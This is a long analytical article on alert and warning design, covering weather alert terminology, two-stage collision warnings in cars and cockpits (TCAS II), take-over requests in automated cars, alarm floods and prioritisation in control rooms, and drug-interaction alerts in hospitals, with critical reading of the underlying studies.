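Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so a score of 14.5% for "advisory" means that most people had a wrong idea of the term rather than no idea. They thought it meant "less certain", when it means "less serious". An amber lamp can cause the same confusion. Someone who makes this mistake prepares for a dangerous storm that may not come, when a mild one is on its way.

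The 70.6% for "watch" may overstate how many people understood the term. "Possible, may be dangerous" was also the most popular answer for the other two terms, so some people may have got "watch" right by choosing the answer they would have given for any weather alert.

Familiarity with a hazard seems to help. About 70% of respondents chose the right meaning for a tornado warning. But recognising a definition is easier than producing one. Carrier Management (2024) reports that nearly half of respondents to a survey in parts of Tennessee, Missouri, Arkansas and Mississippi could not accurately define a tornado warning, and many described a watch instead.

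The terms confuse even people who know them, because they don't form a single scale. If forecasters replace a watch with an advisory, the storm has become more certain but is expected to be less severe. Participants in the Weather Service's focus groups pointed out that people can take this for a downgrade and not know what to do.

### Colours tested as words

The Weather Service considered putting colours into the headlines. The public survey measured whether each headline prompted people to take the appropriate action, such as monitoring the situation or taking shelter. "Level Red Warning" did best at the warning level, and "Level Orange Warning" did better than "advisory".

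The Weather Service then showed two new designs to about 400 people in focus groups and meetings, and most groups disliked having colours in the wording. Participants asked whether red was the worst level or whether there was a purple level above it. A radio listener might hear "warning" and miss "orange", and red seemed odd for extreme cold. Many participants still liked colours on maps, where they can support the words without replacing them.

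The survey respondents were members of the public, while the focus groups were mainly emergency managers, broadcasters, forecasters and mariners, who already knew the old terms and would have to teach the new ones. Each result could therefore be accurate for the group it came from. The focus groups also saw the colour design first every time, with Weather Service staff in the room, which may have made the alternative look better.

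That alternative removed the word "advisory", and the Weather Service adopted the idea in 2021. Plain-language headlines will replace most advisories, while watches and warnings stay. *Making Alerts Actionable and Understandable* (Nagele, 2024) gives the example of "Winter Weather Advisory" becoming "SNOW: Hazardous travel from 4 AM to 11 AM CST Saturday". The two remaining terms would differ only in certainty, with a watch meaning that an event is possible and a warning meaning that it is happening.

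In a survey with about 80,000 responses, 55% of public respondents agreed with the change, as did 77% of forecasters in a separate survey. Agreement is weak evidence that people will understand the new headlines better. Focus group participants also worried that people might pay less attention to an alert without an official name.

The change has not happened. The Weather Service's *NWS Advances Major Changes to Hazard Messaging Headlines* gave 2024 as the earliest date, and its *Public Information Statement 23-49* (2023) moved that to 2025. On 1 September 2026, its *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026) still listed advisories among its current alerts. Smaller parts of the simplification have gone ahead, such as the change from "wind chill" warnings to "extreme cold" warnings in October 2024 (WYDaily, *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold*, 2024).

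The Weather Service is meanwhile adding a top grade. In June 2026 it announced that some blizzard and ice storm warnings would carry the words "Particularly Dangerous Situation" from October, according to Weatherboy's *Particularly Dangerous Blizzards & Ice Storms Possible After October 1, 2026* (2026). The phrase indicates severity, while "watch" and "warning" still indicate certainty, so it doesn't repeat the problem with "advisory".

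The Common Alerting Protocol, a format for sending alerts between computer systems, already has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty, as the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Project* notes. The September 2026 statement proposes making the protocol the main format for weather alerts. An app could then show all three properties, although a person in a hurry may still want one word.

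### Alerts that leave out what the listener knows

People can sometimes understand an unclear warning from context. "Battery low" is ambiguous to someone watching four drones, unless they already expect trouble with the third drone's battery. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether people can fill in such missing details under time pressure.

In one experiment, 114 participants watched a grid of 24 numbers that showed the state of four drones and changed every 2.25 seconds. In each 17-second scene, three or four numbers became critical, and participants had to click on them. Nothing on the screen changed colour, so they had to spot the critical numbers themselves or listen to a voice assistant. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either 75% or 30% of the coming problems.

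One group had an assistant that named problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other group's assistant used a model of what the listener knew to shorten alerts when the listener could fill in the rest from the briefing. It used the time saved to announce other problems.

Participants responded correctly to 95.3% of the shortened alerts, compared with 97.9% of the full alerts from the same assistant. Their first click after a shortened alert was right 93% of the time, although the words alone would have led them to a correct number only 29% of the time. After a shortened alert ended, participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond than after a full one, but the shortened alerts were more than a second shorter, so participants still responded sooner overall.

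The 95.3% slightly overstates how well participants did, because a click on any critical number that fitted the alert counted as correct. When a shortened alert could refer to three critical numbers, participants caught each of them only 73% of the time.

The group with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. Almost all of this gain came in scenes with a sparse briefing, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%. The adaptive assistant announced 94% of the problems that the briefing had left out, while the other assistant announced 38%. Its choice of problems and its timing may therefore have mattered as much as its shorter wording, and Das and colleagues say their design can't separate the three. The assistant also had the exact contents of each briefing. A real system would have to estimate what an operator knows, and a wrong estimate could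 produce a message that leaves out something the operator needs.

Every alert in the experiment was true, so participants never had to work out whether there was a problem. They sometimes had to work out which drone the assistant meant, but they could do that by remembering the briefing or finding the number on the screen. When a yellow lamp is usually wrong, an operator may know exactly what yellow means and still not know whether this alert is true, and better wording won't help them find out.

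## Early warnings: time gained and false alerts added

An alert system can also give its levels one after another as a danger approaches. The first comes early, when the detector has little evidence, and the second comes when it has more. Like any lenient threshold, the early level adds false alerts, but it gives people extra time.

### A closing gap between two cars

The numbers in this example are invented. A car is closing on the car ahead at 20 metres per second. The first alert comes at a gap of 100 metres, 5 seconds from a collision, and the second at 60 metres, 3 seconds from a collision. An attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, during which the gap shrinks by 30 metres. A distracted driver takes 2.5 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 50 metres. Hard braking then reduces the closing speed by 8 metres per second every second, so the gap shrinks by another 25 metres before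 the car stops closing.

If the system gives only the second alert, the attentive driver needs 55 of the 60 metres and avoids a collision, but the distracted driver needs 75 metres and hits the car ahead. An earlier alert may prevent this collision, depending on how the distracted driver responds.

| Response to the first alert | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes | Avoids the collision with 25 metres to spare |
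| Looks at the road, then brakes at the second alert | Avoids the collision with 5 metres to spare |
| Does nothing until the second alert | Hits the car ahead at a closing speed of about 56 km/h |

The middle row assumes that a driver who is already watching the road reacts as fast as an attentive one.

Now suppose that 1,000 such approaches trigger the first alert. In 900 of them the gap stops closing before the second alert, perhaps because the car ahead turns off. The other 100 trigger the second alert, and 20 of those would end in a collision if nobody responded. The positive predictive value (PPV) is then 20% for the second alert but only 2% for the first. If every real danger triggers both alerts, the two values are related:

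PPV of the first alert = share of first alerts that a second one follows × PPV of the second alert

Suppose a tenth of first alerts lead to a second, and a fifth of second alerts require hard braking. The probability that a first alert will require hard braking is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. Over 1,000 first alerts, a driver who braked hard at every one would do so needlessly 980 times, compared with 80 times for a driver who waited for the second. Waiting is therefore sensible for an attentive driver, who can still stop in time, but dangerous for a distracted driver who doesn't look up at the first alert.

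### Two stages in the cockpit

Airliners carry a mature two-stage system called TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works independently of air traffic control and tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which reply to radio signals with data such as altitude. TCAS II and its successor, ACAS Xa/Xo, are the only such systems now mandated in Europe, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic.

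The first stage is a traffic advisory, which tells the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. The second is a resolution advisory, which tells them how to avoid it by climbing, descending or limiting their vertical speed. The FAA's booklet on TCAS II explains that both depend mainly on the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time left (seconds) = distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

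The system also estimates the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. In the basic case, it gives an advisory when both times fall below a threshold that depends on altitude. It also uses fixed distance limits, because two aircraft closing very slowly could otherwise come near each other without an alert.

| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
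| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | None | – |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 15 s |
| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 13 s |

At 8,000 feet, for example, two aircraft closing at 720 knots get a traffic advisory when they are about 8 nautical miles apart and a resolution advisory at about 5.

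At the first stage, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber or yellow. The pilots should look for that aircraft and prepare for a possible resolution advisory, but they must not change their flight path based on the traffic advisory alone.

At the second stage, the voice gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". The pilot flying should disconnect the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, normally aiming for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If a controller's instruction conflicts with the advisory, the pilot should follow the advisory. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* makes this a legal duty unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. The FAA also exempts crews who have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it.

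A pilot who does nothing at the first stage usually still has enough time to respond at the second. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at 8,000 feet on a collision course, and only one manoeuvres. Its pilot takes 5 seconds to respond to the resolution advisory, and the aircraft takes about 3 more to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. By the closest point, it has climbed or descended about 460 feet, more than the 350 feet of separation that TCAS II aims for at that altitude. The same calculation gives enough separation in the higher altitude bands and in the band just below. In the lowest band with resolution advisories, it gives only about 210 feet, short of the 300-foot goal.

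### Pilots who act on the first stage

Only about one traffic advisory in ten leads to a resolution advisory, according to the ACAS II Bulletin's *"Traffic, traffic" TCAS Traffic Advisories* (2012). A pilot who manoeuvred at every traffic advisory would therefore mostly avoid aircraft that were never going to come close enough to trigger a resolution advisory.

An early manoeuvre can also create the danger it is meant to avoid. The traffic display shows other aircraft's directions imprecisely and doesn't show what their pilots intend to do. TCAS II coordinates resolution advisories between two equipped aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends, but it doesn't coordinate traffic advisories. The Bulletin describes a case in which two aircraft on crossing tracks get traffic advisories but would stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. One crew misreads the display and turns right five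 seconds later. Both aircraft then get resolution advisories and pass 1.7 nautical miles apart.

Trained pilots sometimes act too early, on a traffic advisory alone. In one incident the Bulletin describes, an Airbus crew turned by 10 degrees about twenty seconds before passing a Boeing, although the controller had already arranged enough separation. When the controller asked which kind of advisory they had received, the pilot replied, "No, it was the beginning," which suggests it was only a traffic advisory. In another incident, a Boeing 767 crew climbed after a traffic advisory while the aircraft below them was also climbing. A later ACAS II Bulletin describes a crew who stopped a descent because of a traffic advisory. These cases don't show how often pilots act too early.

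Some resolution advisories come without a traffic advisory first, mainly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A pilot who has learned to expect two stages may then have no time to prepare.

### Pilots who don't follow the second stage

In a survey of 3,800 pilots at the end of 2016, more than a third had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years, and 15% of those had not followed one. Blajev and Drozdowski report in *TCAS RA not followed* that, of those who had not followed one, 46% did not manoeuvre, 35% changed height too slowly, 13% changed height too quickly, and 6% went the wrong way.

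The most common reason, given by 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. This suggests a conflict between the stages, because the traffic advisory directs pilots to look for the aircraft, and those who see it can then decide to ignore the resolution advisory. The aircraft they see may not even be the one that triggered the alert. However, the pilots' answers showed no significant difference in how often they followed resolution advisories with and without a traffic advisory first. That counts against the idea that the first stage reduces compliance, but it gives no sign that it increases compliance either. The survey relied on memories up to five years old.

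Radar data show worse compliance than pilots' own reports do. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 resolution advisories from a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe. Pilots often failed to follow them correctly, and for some types only about a third of the responses were correct. The same researchers' article *What's Going On Up There?* classes only 38% of advisories as followed, with a marked improvement 12 seconds after the alert.

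The 38% figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to describe aircraft 8 seconds after the alert. Michalski and Drozdowski calculate that a pilot in level flight who responds exactly as the standard allows needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so they added a second method that gives credit for a manoeuvre still under way. The radar system also updated only every four seconds, which made the timing uncertain. But even after 12 seconds, pilots had not flown almost a third of the advisories correctly, so the timing of the measurements can't fully explain the problem.

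The radar study's results show that two stages don't guarantee a correct response. They don't show whether a single stage would work better, because the study didn't compare advisories with and without a first stage. It also didn't examine why pilots responded as they did. One remedy is to automate the response instead of adding another warning. For example, Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly resolution advisories using the autopilot and flight director, the display that guides the pilot's steering.

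A crew can also lose the second stage without noticing. In a separate 14-day sample, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of about 122,000 airline flights reported a mode that gives only traffic advisories. They left out short periods and low altitudes, where pilots may have good reason to choose this mode. Some of the remaining cases may have been equipment faults. Because the display still shows nearby traffic in this mode, pilots may assume the whole system is working.

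### Graded collision warnings in cars

Drivers get much less training than pilots, so a graded warning has to work for people who may never have thought about its stages. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes tested one on 40 people in a driving simulator in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (2004). The drivers followed another car at 55 miles per hour while using a voice-controlled email system. The car ahead braked 21 times, at three levels of severity.

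Half the drivers had a single-stage warning that came only when the car ahead braked severely. The others had a graded warning that also came at milder braking and grew stronger as the threat increased. Each warning combined a picture with either a sound or a vibrating seat. Drivers in the graded group received 21 warnings each, and those in the single-stage group received three. In both groups two-thirds of the warnings required no response, so the two types of warning had the same positive predictive value (PPV). On the road, an early alert would usually have a lower PPV.

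At the end of the last drive, the car ahead braked so hard that drivers had to respond to avoid a collision. Seven of the 20 drivers with the single-stage warning crashed, compared with three of the 20 with the graded one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.144). Lee and colleagues also measured each driver's safety margin, which is how close the driver came to a collision, in seconds. The graded group's average margin was only 0.03 seconds larger across all the events, but substantially larger in the severe event that required braking.

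Practice could explain some of this benefit. By the time of the dangerous event, the graded group had received 20 warnings and the single-stage group only two. Twenty warnings without a serious danger might also have produced a cry-wolf effect, but Lee and colleagues found no sign of one. The drivers spent less than an hour in the simulator, which is too short to predict how they would respond after months of such warnings.

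The two groups also behaved differently when the car ahead braked briefly and no response was necessary.

| Response to harmless braking | Graded | Single-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Did not slow down | 24 (9%) | 116 (41%) |
| Released the accelerator | 245 (89%) | 150 (54%) |
| Braked | 7 (3%) | 14 (5%) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that graded warnings cause fewer inappropriate responses, because releasing the accelerator is a mild precaution, while needless braking could cause a rear-end crash. But the single-stage group received a warning for only about 40 of these 280 events, so most of the drivers who didn't slow down had no warning to respond to. The difference in braking is seven events. The clearer result is that graded warnings led drivers to take a small precaution with little downside.

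In a second experiment, 20 new drivers ranked the four designs from 1 to 4 for trust and for annoyance, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

| Warning | Trust | Annoyance |
|---|---|---|
| Graded vibration | 3.06 | 2.00 |
| Single-stage vibration | 2.75 | 2.06 |
| Graded sound | 2.13 | 2.88 |
| Single-stage sound | 2.06 | 3.31 |

The abstract states that drivers trusted graded alerts more than single-stage ones, but the reported tests show only that they trusted graded vibration more than either type of sound alert. Changing from sound to vibration made a larger difference than adding stages, and the extra warnings didn't make the graded systems more annoying. *Driver Preference of Collision Warning Strategy and Modality*, by Hoffman, Lee and Hayes, likewise reports that drivers preferred graded vibration to vibration only when a collision was imminent. The same three researchers did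 both pieces of work, so the second adds little independent support.

### Taking back control of an automated car

Some automated cars let drivers do other things until the system reaches its limits. The car then makes a take-over request, asking the driver to resume control. A one-step request is a single alert. A two-step request starts with a warning, after which the driver may take over, followed by an alarm, when the driver must take over.

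Epple, Roche and Brandenburg studied drivers who received two-step requests. A substantial number waited for the second step, which led to more crashes, and the situation became more critical the longer drivers took to respond. The researchers suggest giving the second step earlier. Their study shows that drivers may not act early even when the first step comes in time. However, they compared early and late responders, so the study doesn't show that a one-step request would have prevented the crashes. Drivers who wait for an alarm might also respond late to a single request.

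A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had more time to resume control generally took longer to do so but drove better once they had. They may use the extra seconds to look around before touching the wheel. A designer who judges a warning only by reaction time could therefore choose one that produces hurried responses.

*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) proposes a take-over warning that adapts to the driver's state, based on two studies in which people typed or searched a display while the car drove. The studies varied the time available and the position of the display, and measured drivers' mental state and awareness of the situation. They did not compare one-stage with two-stage warnings, so they don't show whether an adaptive warning would benefit from an extra stage.

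### Noticing, deciding and acting

Designers often add an early warning stage, hoping people will detect danger sooner. But noticing an alert sooner doesn't always lead to an earlier decision, and people who decide quickly can still do the wrong thing. The studies measured different parts of this process.

| Study | Noticing or deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Time until the driver released the accelerator | Braking force, safety margin and collisions |
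| Epple and colleagues | Whether drivers took over after the first or second step | Crashes |
| Blajev and Drozdowski | Pilots' reasons for not following advisories | Pilots' own accounts of their manoeuvres |
| Michalski and Drozdowski | – | Vertical speed after the advisory |

None of these measures captures only how quickly a driver notices a warning. The time until a driver releases the accelerator comes closest, but it also includes the decision to do so. Lee and colleagues don't report that graded warnings shortened this time. They found that some drivers lifted their foot at once and then assessed the situation, while others looked first and responded only if they had to. A driver who looks first may notice the warning just as early but appear slower.

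Evidence that an extra stage speeds up decisions is also weak. In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, a third level had no overall effect on response times. A general finding from psychology, the Hick-Hyman law, even predicts a delay. For equally likely signals, it gives:

response time = a + b × log₂(number of possible signals)

Here a and b are constants for a particular person and task. Going from two possible signals to four adds b to the response time, because the person has to work out which signal has come. An early warning that comes several seconds sooner can still lead to earlier action, since the head start may be much larger than this delay.

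A pilot can notice an alert and respond promptly but still do the wrong thing. An older TCAS II instruction, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always required pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but some increased their vertical speed instead. According to the FAA's booklet, the current version replaced this instruction with "Level off, level off", which makes the required action clear. An earlier traffic advisory would not have helped a pilot who misunderstood the instruction that followed.

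### When a first stage prepares people and when they wait

A first stage is most likely to prepare people if it calls for its own action, one that does little harm when the alert is false. Pilots can look for traffic and drivers can lift a foot from the accelerator, even if most early alerts lead to nothing. Designers of automated cars have proposed a similar first stage, a "monitoring request" for the driver to watch the road before any request to take over.

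People have more reason to wait for the second stage if the required action is the same at both stages but optional at the first. Drivers in the study by Epple and colleagues could take over at the warning or wait until the alarm, and waiting let them carry on with what they were doing. If earlier warnings had often not been followed by an alarm, waiting would seem even more sensible. Training and a clear rule may help people use the first stage correctly, though the pilots who manoeuvred in response to a traffic advisory had both.

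Designers can check a two-stage system by working out what happens to someone who ignores the first alert. In the car illustration, the distracted driver crashes, so the second alert comes too late for anyone who ignores the first. Moving the second alert from 60 metres to 80 would let that driver stop with 5 metres to spare. It would also make the second alert less reliable, because more of the approaches that trigger it would be harmless.

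## Priorities when many alerts arrive at once

A two-stage warning follows one hazard as it gets closer, but in a control room one failure can set off hundreds of alerts about different pieces of equipment within minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood. The operator can't handle every alert at once, so designers give each one a priority, usually high, medium or low, to show which to handle first. The priority depends mainly on how much harm would follow if nobody responded.

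Ranking alerts this way is different from showing how likely they are to be true. Suppose an alert about a leak that would cost £10,000 is 90% likely to be true, and a simultaneous alert about a fire that would cost £1 million is 5% likely to be true. Ignoring the leak alert would cost £9,000 on average, and ignoring the fire alert would cost £50,000. If both take equally long to deal with, the operator should start with the fire alert, even though it is probably false and a likelihood alarm system would give the leak alert the stronger level.

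### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid hydrocarbons backed up and overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe from the drum broke. Roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

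The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alerts, or one every 2.4 seconds. The priorities gave them little help because engineers had configured 87% of the 2,040 alerts as high priority, although many only provided information.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alerts as one of several failings. The displays also lacked an overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, so better alert priorities might not have prevented the explosion.

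### The rules that followed

The British industry association EEMUA published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62682, which is largely based on ISA-18.2, in 2014. The main recommendations in all three are similar.

| Measure | Recommendation |
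|---|---|
| Average rate for one operator | About 1 alert every 10 minutes, and at most 2 |
| Start of an alarm flood | 10 alerts in 10 minutes for one operator |
| Time spent in floods | Less than 1% |
| Share of alerts at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

EEMUA 191 adds that more than 100 alerts in the first ten minutes of a major upset is definitely excessive and will probably lead an operator to stop using the alarm system. If the two operators at Milford Haven had shared the alerts equally, each would have received about 125 every ten minutes. These limits come mostly from industry experience and judgement, so they are better treated as warning signs than as exact points at which operators fail.

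The standards also require every alert to have a defined response. Engineers review each alert and record what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how much time they have. If the operator has nothing to do, the event shouldn't set off an alert. After the explosion, *Milford Haven Incident Summary 24 Jul 94*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, similarly recommends documenting the response to each alert and limiting the total to what one operator can monitor. It also recommends a critical alert for high liquid levels in flare drums, so a plant may need to add an important alert even while reducing the total.

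Under ISA-18.2, an alert's priority depends on how severe the consequences are and how much time there is to respond. The standard for medical alarms uses the same two factors.

### When too much is ranked high

A simple model from queueing theory shows why the high-priority group has to be small. Suppose that alerts arrive at random and that an operator takes 20 seconds on average to deal with one. The operator drops any other alert as soon as a high-priority one comes. Then:

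average time to deal with a high-priority alert = t ÷ (1 − h × n × t)

Here t is the average handling time in minutes, n is the number of alerts per minute, and h is the share ranked high. The result includes the alert's waiting time. If h × n × t reaches 1, high-priority alerts arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the backlog keeps growing. The table gives results for a busy period with 2 alerts a minute and for 12.5 a minute, each operator's share at Milford Haven.

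| Share ranked high | 2 alerts a minute | 12.5 alerts a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 20% | 23 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 50% | 30 seconds | Growing backlog |
| 87% | 48 seconds | Growing backlog |
| 100% (no ranking) | 60 seconds | Growing backlog |

If 5% of alerts are ranked high, the operator can keep up with the high-priority ones even in the flood. If 87% are, about 11 high-priority alerts arrive a minute, and the operator can handle three a minute. In the model, the alerts in a flood have the same mix of priorities as alerts across the whole system, which may not be true in a real accident.

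Too many alerts can end up ranked as high priority without anyone making an obviously bad decision. An engineer configuring one alert thinks about the harm if an operator misses it, and may expect to be blamed if that happens. Ranking it high also means operators will reach other alerts later, but this is hard to see when looking at alerts one at a time. Recommending what share of alerts should get each priority makes engineers compare them.

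The model also overestimates the benefit of ranking, because it leaves out the time operators spend on low-priority alerts. If an operator at Milford Haven had spent 3 seconds reading each alert, reading would have taken more than half of every minute. Ranking saves reading time only if the display hides the less important alerts or moves them elsewhere.

### Prioritised alerts in a simulated plant

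*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested prioritised alerts in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. One of the four groups had ordinary alerts and paper procedures. The other three had prioritised alerts, the first with paper procedures, the second with on-screen procedures, and the third with on-screen procedures and an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed a few recovery steps.

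Participants dealt with three faults. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank and caused no alarm flood. The third, a cooling failure that could overheat the reactor, set off a flood. Participants could not repair this failure from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes, by which time a worker on site was supposed to have fixed it.

| Comparison | Tank faults | Cooling failure with alarm flood |
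|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alerts against ordinary ones | Little difference | Fewer errors (p = 0.034) and longer control of the reactor (p = 0.002) |
| AI support against the same display without it | Faster reactions and recovery, with fewer alerts | More alerts acknowledged, but no other significant difference |

Participants with prioritised alerts kept the reactor under control for longer during the flood of alerts. Amazu and colleagues describe this longer "response time" as a drawback, but they defined response time for this fault as how long participants kept control, so a longer time is better. It is unclear which group came closer to the correct setting. The paper reports that participants with ordinary alerts were more "accurate" in the flood, but it measures accuracy as a squared error, in which a higher number means a worse result.

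The benefit in the flood may not come from ranking alone. Amazu and colleagues call the system "alarm prioritisation" in some places, but elsewhere they say its purpose is to filter out non-critical alerts. The number of alerts in the flood was about the same in both groups, but that count includes every alert the simulator activated, even those participants didn't see. The researchers also made 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach p = 0.05 by chance. The results are encouraging for prioritised alerts but don't show that prioritising works without filtering.

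The AI support stopped helping when the situation became hardest. Participants may have had too many alerts to use its advice. Another possible reason is that early detection helps most when an operator can fix the fault, and nobody in the control room could fix the cooling. The flood of alerts and the unfixable fault occurred together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. With 21 people in each of the two groups, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

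### Drug alerts in two hospitals

Hospital doctors also receive large numbers of ranked alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor if the combination could be harmful. The doctor can accept the alert, usually by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and keep the order.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity ("tiering"), and the other did not. The study covered 71,350 alerts from one year.

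| Alerts | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

At the tiered hospital, the most severe alerts were "hard stops", which prevented the doctor from continuing with the order. The 100% therefore doesn't show that doctors took these alerts more seriously.

Hard stops barely affect the overall comparison, however. They made up only 0.2% of alerts at the tiered hospital, or about 64 of 31,876, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009). The difference between 29% and 10% therefore comes from less severe alerts, which doctors could override.

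Accounts of the study disagree about what caused this difference. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. Patient Safety Solutions says that at the untiered hospital, alerts didn't interrupt doctors at all. If that is right, the tiered hospital may have done better because its alerts were harder to overlook. The two hospitals also had different doctors, patients and ordering systems, and Paterno and colleagues did not measure acceptance before and after either hospital introduced tiers. Their comparison shows that tiering was associated with higher acceptance, but not that it caused it.

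A severity label may have little effect by itself. Patient Safety Solutions also describes a 2009 study by Isaac and colleagues in which doctors prescribing outside hospital accepted only 9.2% of interaction alerts and were only slightly more likely to accept the high-severity ones. In an earlier study by Shah and colleagues, from the same health system as the two hospitals, doctors accepted 67% of interruptive alerts. Those alerts probably came from a list that focused more on clinically important problems. Which alerts the software shows may therefore matter more than how it ranks them.

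*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels drug alerts should have or what to call them. The experts it consulted thought severity should reflect the benefits of a drug combination as well as its risks. But the companies that supply interaction databases know nothing about individual patients, so they have to rank each combination for a generic patient.

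### What an override means

More recent studies still find that doctors override most drug alerts, including those at the top level. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

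At the Saudi hospital, doctors who overrode an alert often intended to follow its advice without cancelling the order, so these figures don't mean that doctors ignored nine alerts in ten. The most common reason for overriding, given in 33% of cases, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. Another 27.1% of the reasons were that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended. However, Alanazi and colleagues relied on the reasons doctors selected, and a busy doctor may pick any reason that closes the window.

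Reviews of individual cases also suggest that many overrides are reasonable. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68.2% of a sample of overrides in primary care to be appropriate. At the large teaching hospital, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found medical grounds for acting before the next regular visit in only one alert out of eleven, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 9%, the same as the pump detector in the opening example. However, the doctor had not acted in the cases that did call for action.

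Acceptance rates are a poor target for designers because a hospital could reach 100% by making every alert a hard stop, which would also block drug combinations that a patient needs. A milder measure is to ask for a reason when someone overrides an alert. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* describes a hospital in Jeddah with four severity levels, where anyone who overrides a red alert, the top level, must explain why. This rule makes the top level different from the others in practice, and the doctor still makes the decision.

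### Removing alerts

Most alerts in these systems need no action, so removing some of them should save time that ranking them can't. In January 2014, a Baltimore hospital stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compares the five months before and after the change.

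The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, which meant about 22,700 fewer interrupted orders in five months. Acceptance changed much less. Among orders with a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and doctors and other staff accepted 3.9% of them, up from 2.1%.

Even this small rise may not mean that staff paid more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts but only about 1.5% of intermediate ones, the average before the change would have been 2.1%, and removing the intermediate alerts would have raised it to 3.9% without changing anyone's behaviour. The number of accepted interaction alerts also fell, from 398 to 175. Some of the lost acceptances might have prevented harm, but the study didn't measure effects on patients.

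The hospital had also hoped that staff would pay more attention to other kinds of alert. Instead, acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, and acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%. Many alerts remained, and the software showed them all in the same font and colour. Knight and colleagues note that earlier studies of reducing drug alerts also had inconsistent results.

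Control-room research gives another reason to be cautious about removing alerts. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues argue in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that operators use alerts to follow what a plant is doing, even when no action is needed. They cite a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita of a display that removed 80% of alerts and colour-coded the rest by the response required. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control than those with a conventional display. Because the colours changed too, removing alerts may not have caused these results.

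Stanton and colleagues then tested whether the share of irrelevant alerts or the speed at which alerts arrive makes important ones hard to spot. Forty-five people sorted a scrolling list of messages into four types of target alert and "non-target", while also comparing rotated shapes. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, which came every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The share of targets had no significant effect, but people detected targets less well when messages came every second than at the slower speeds.

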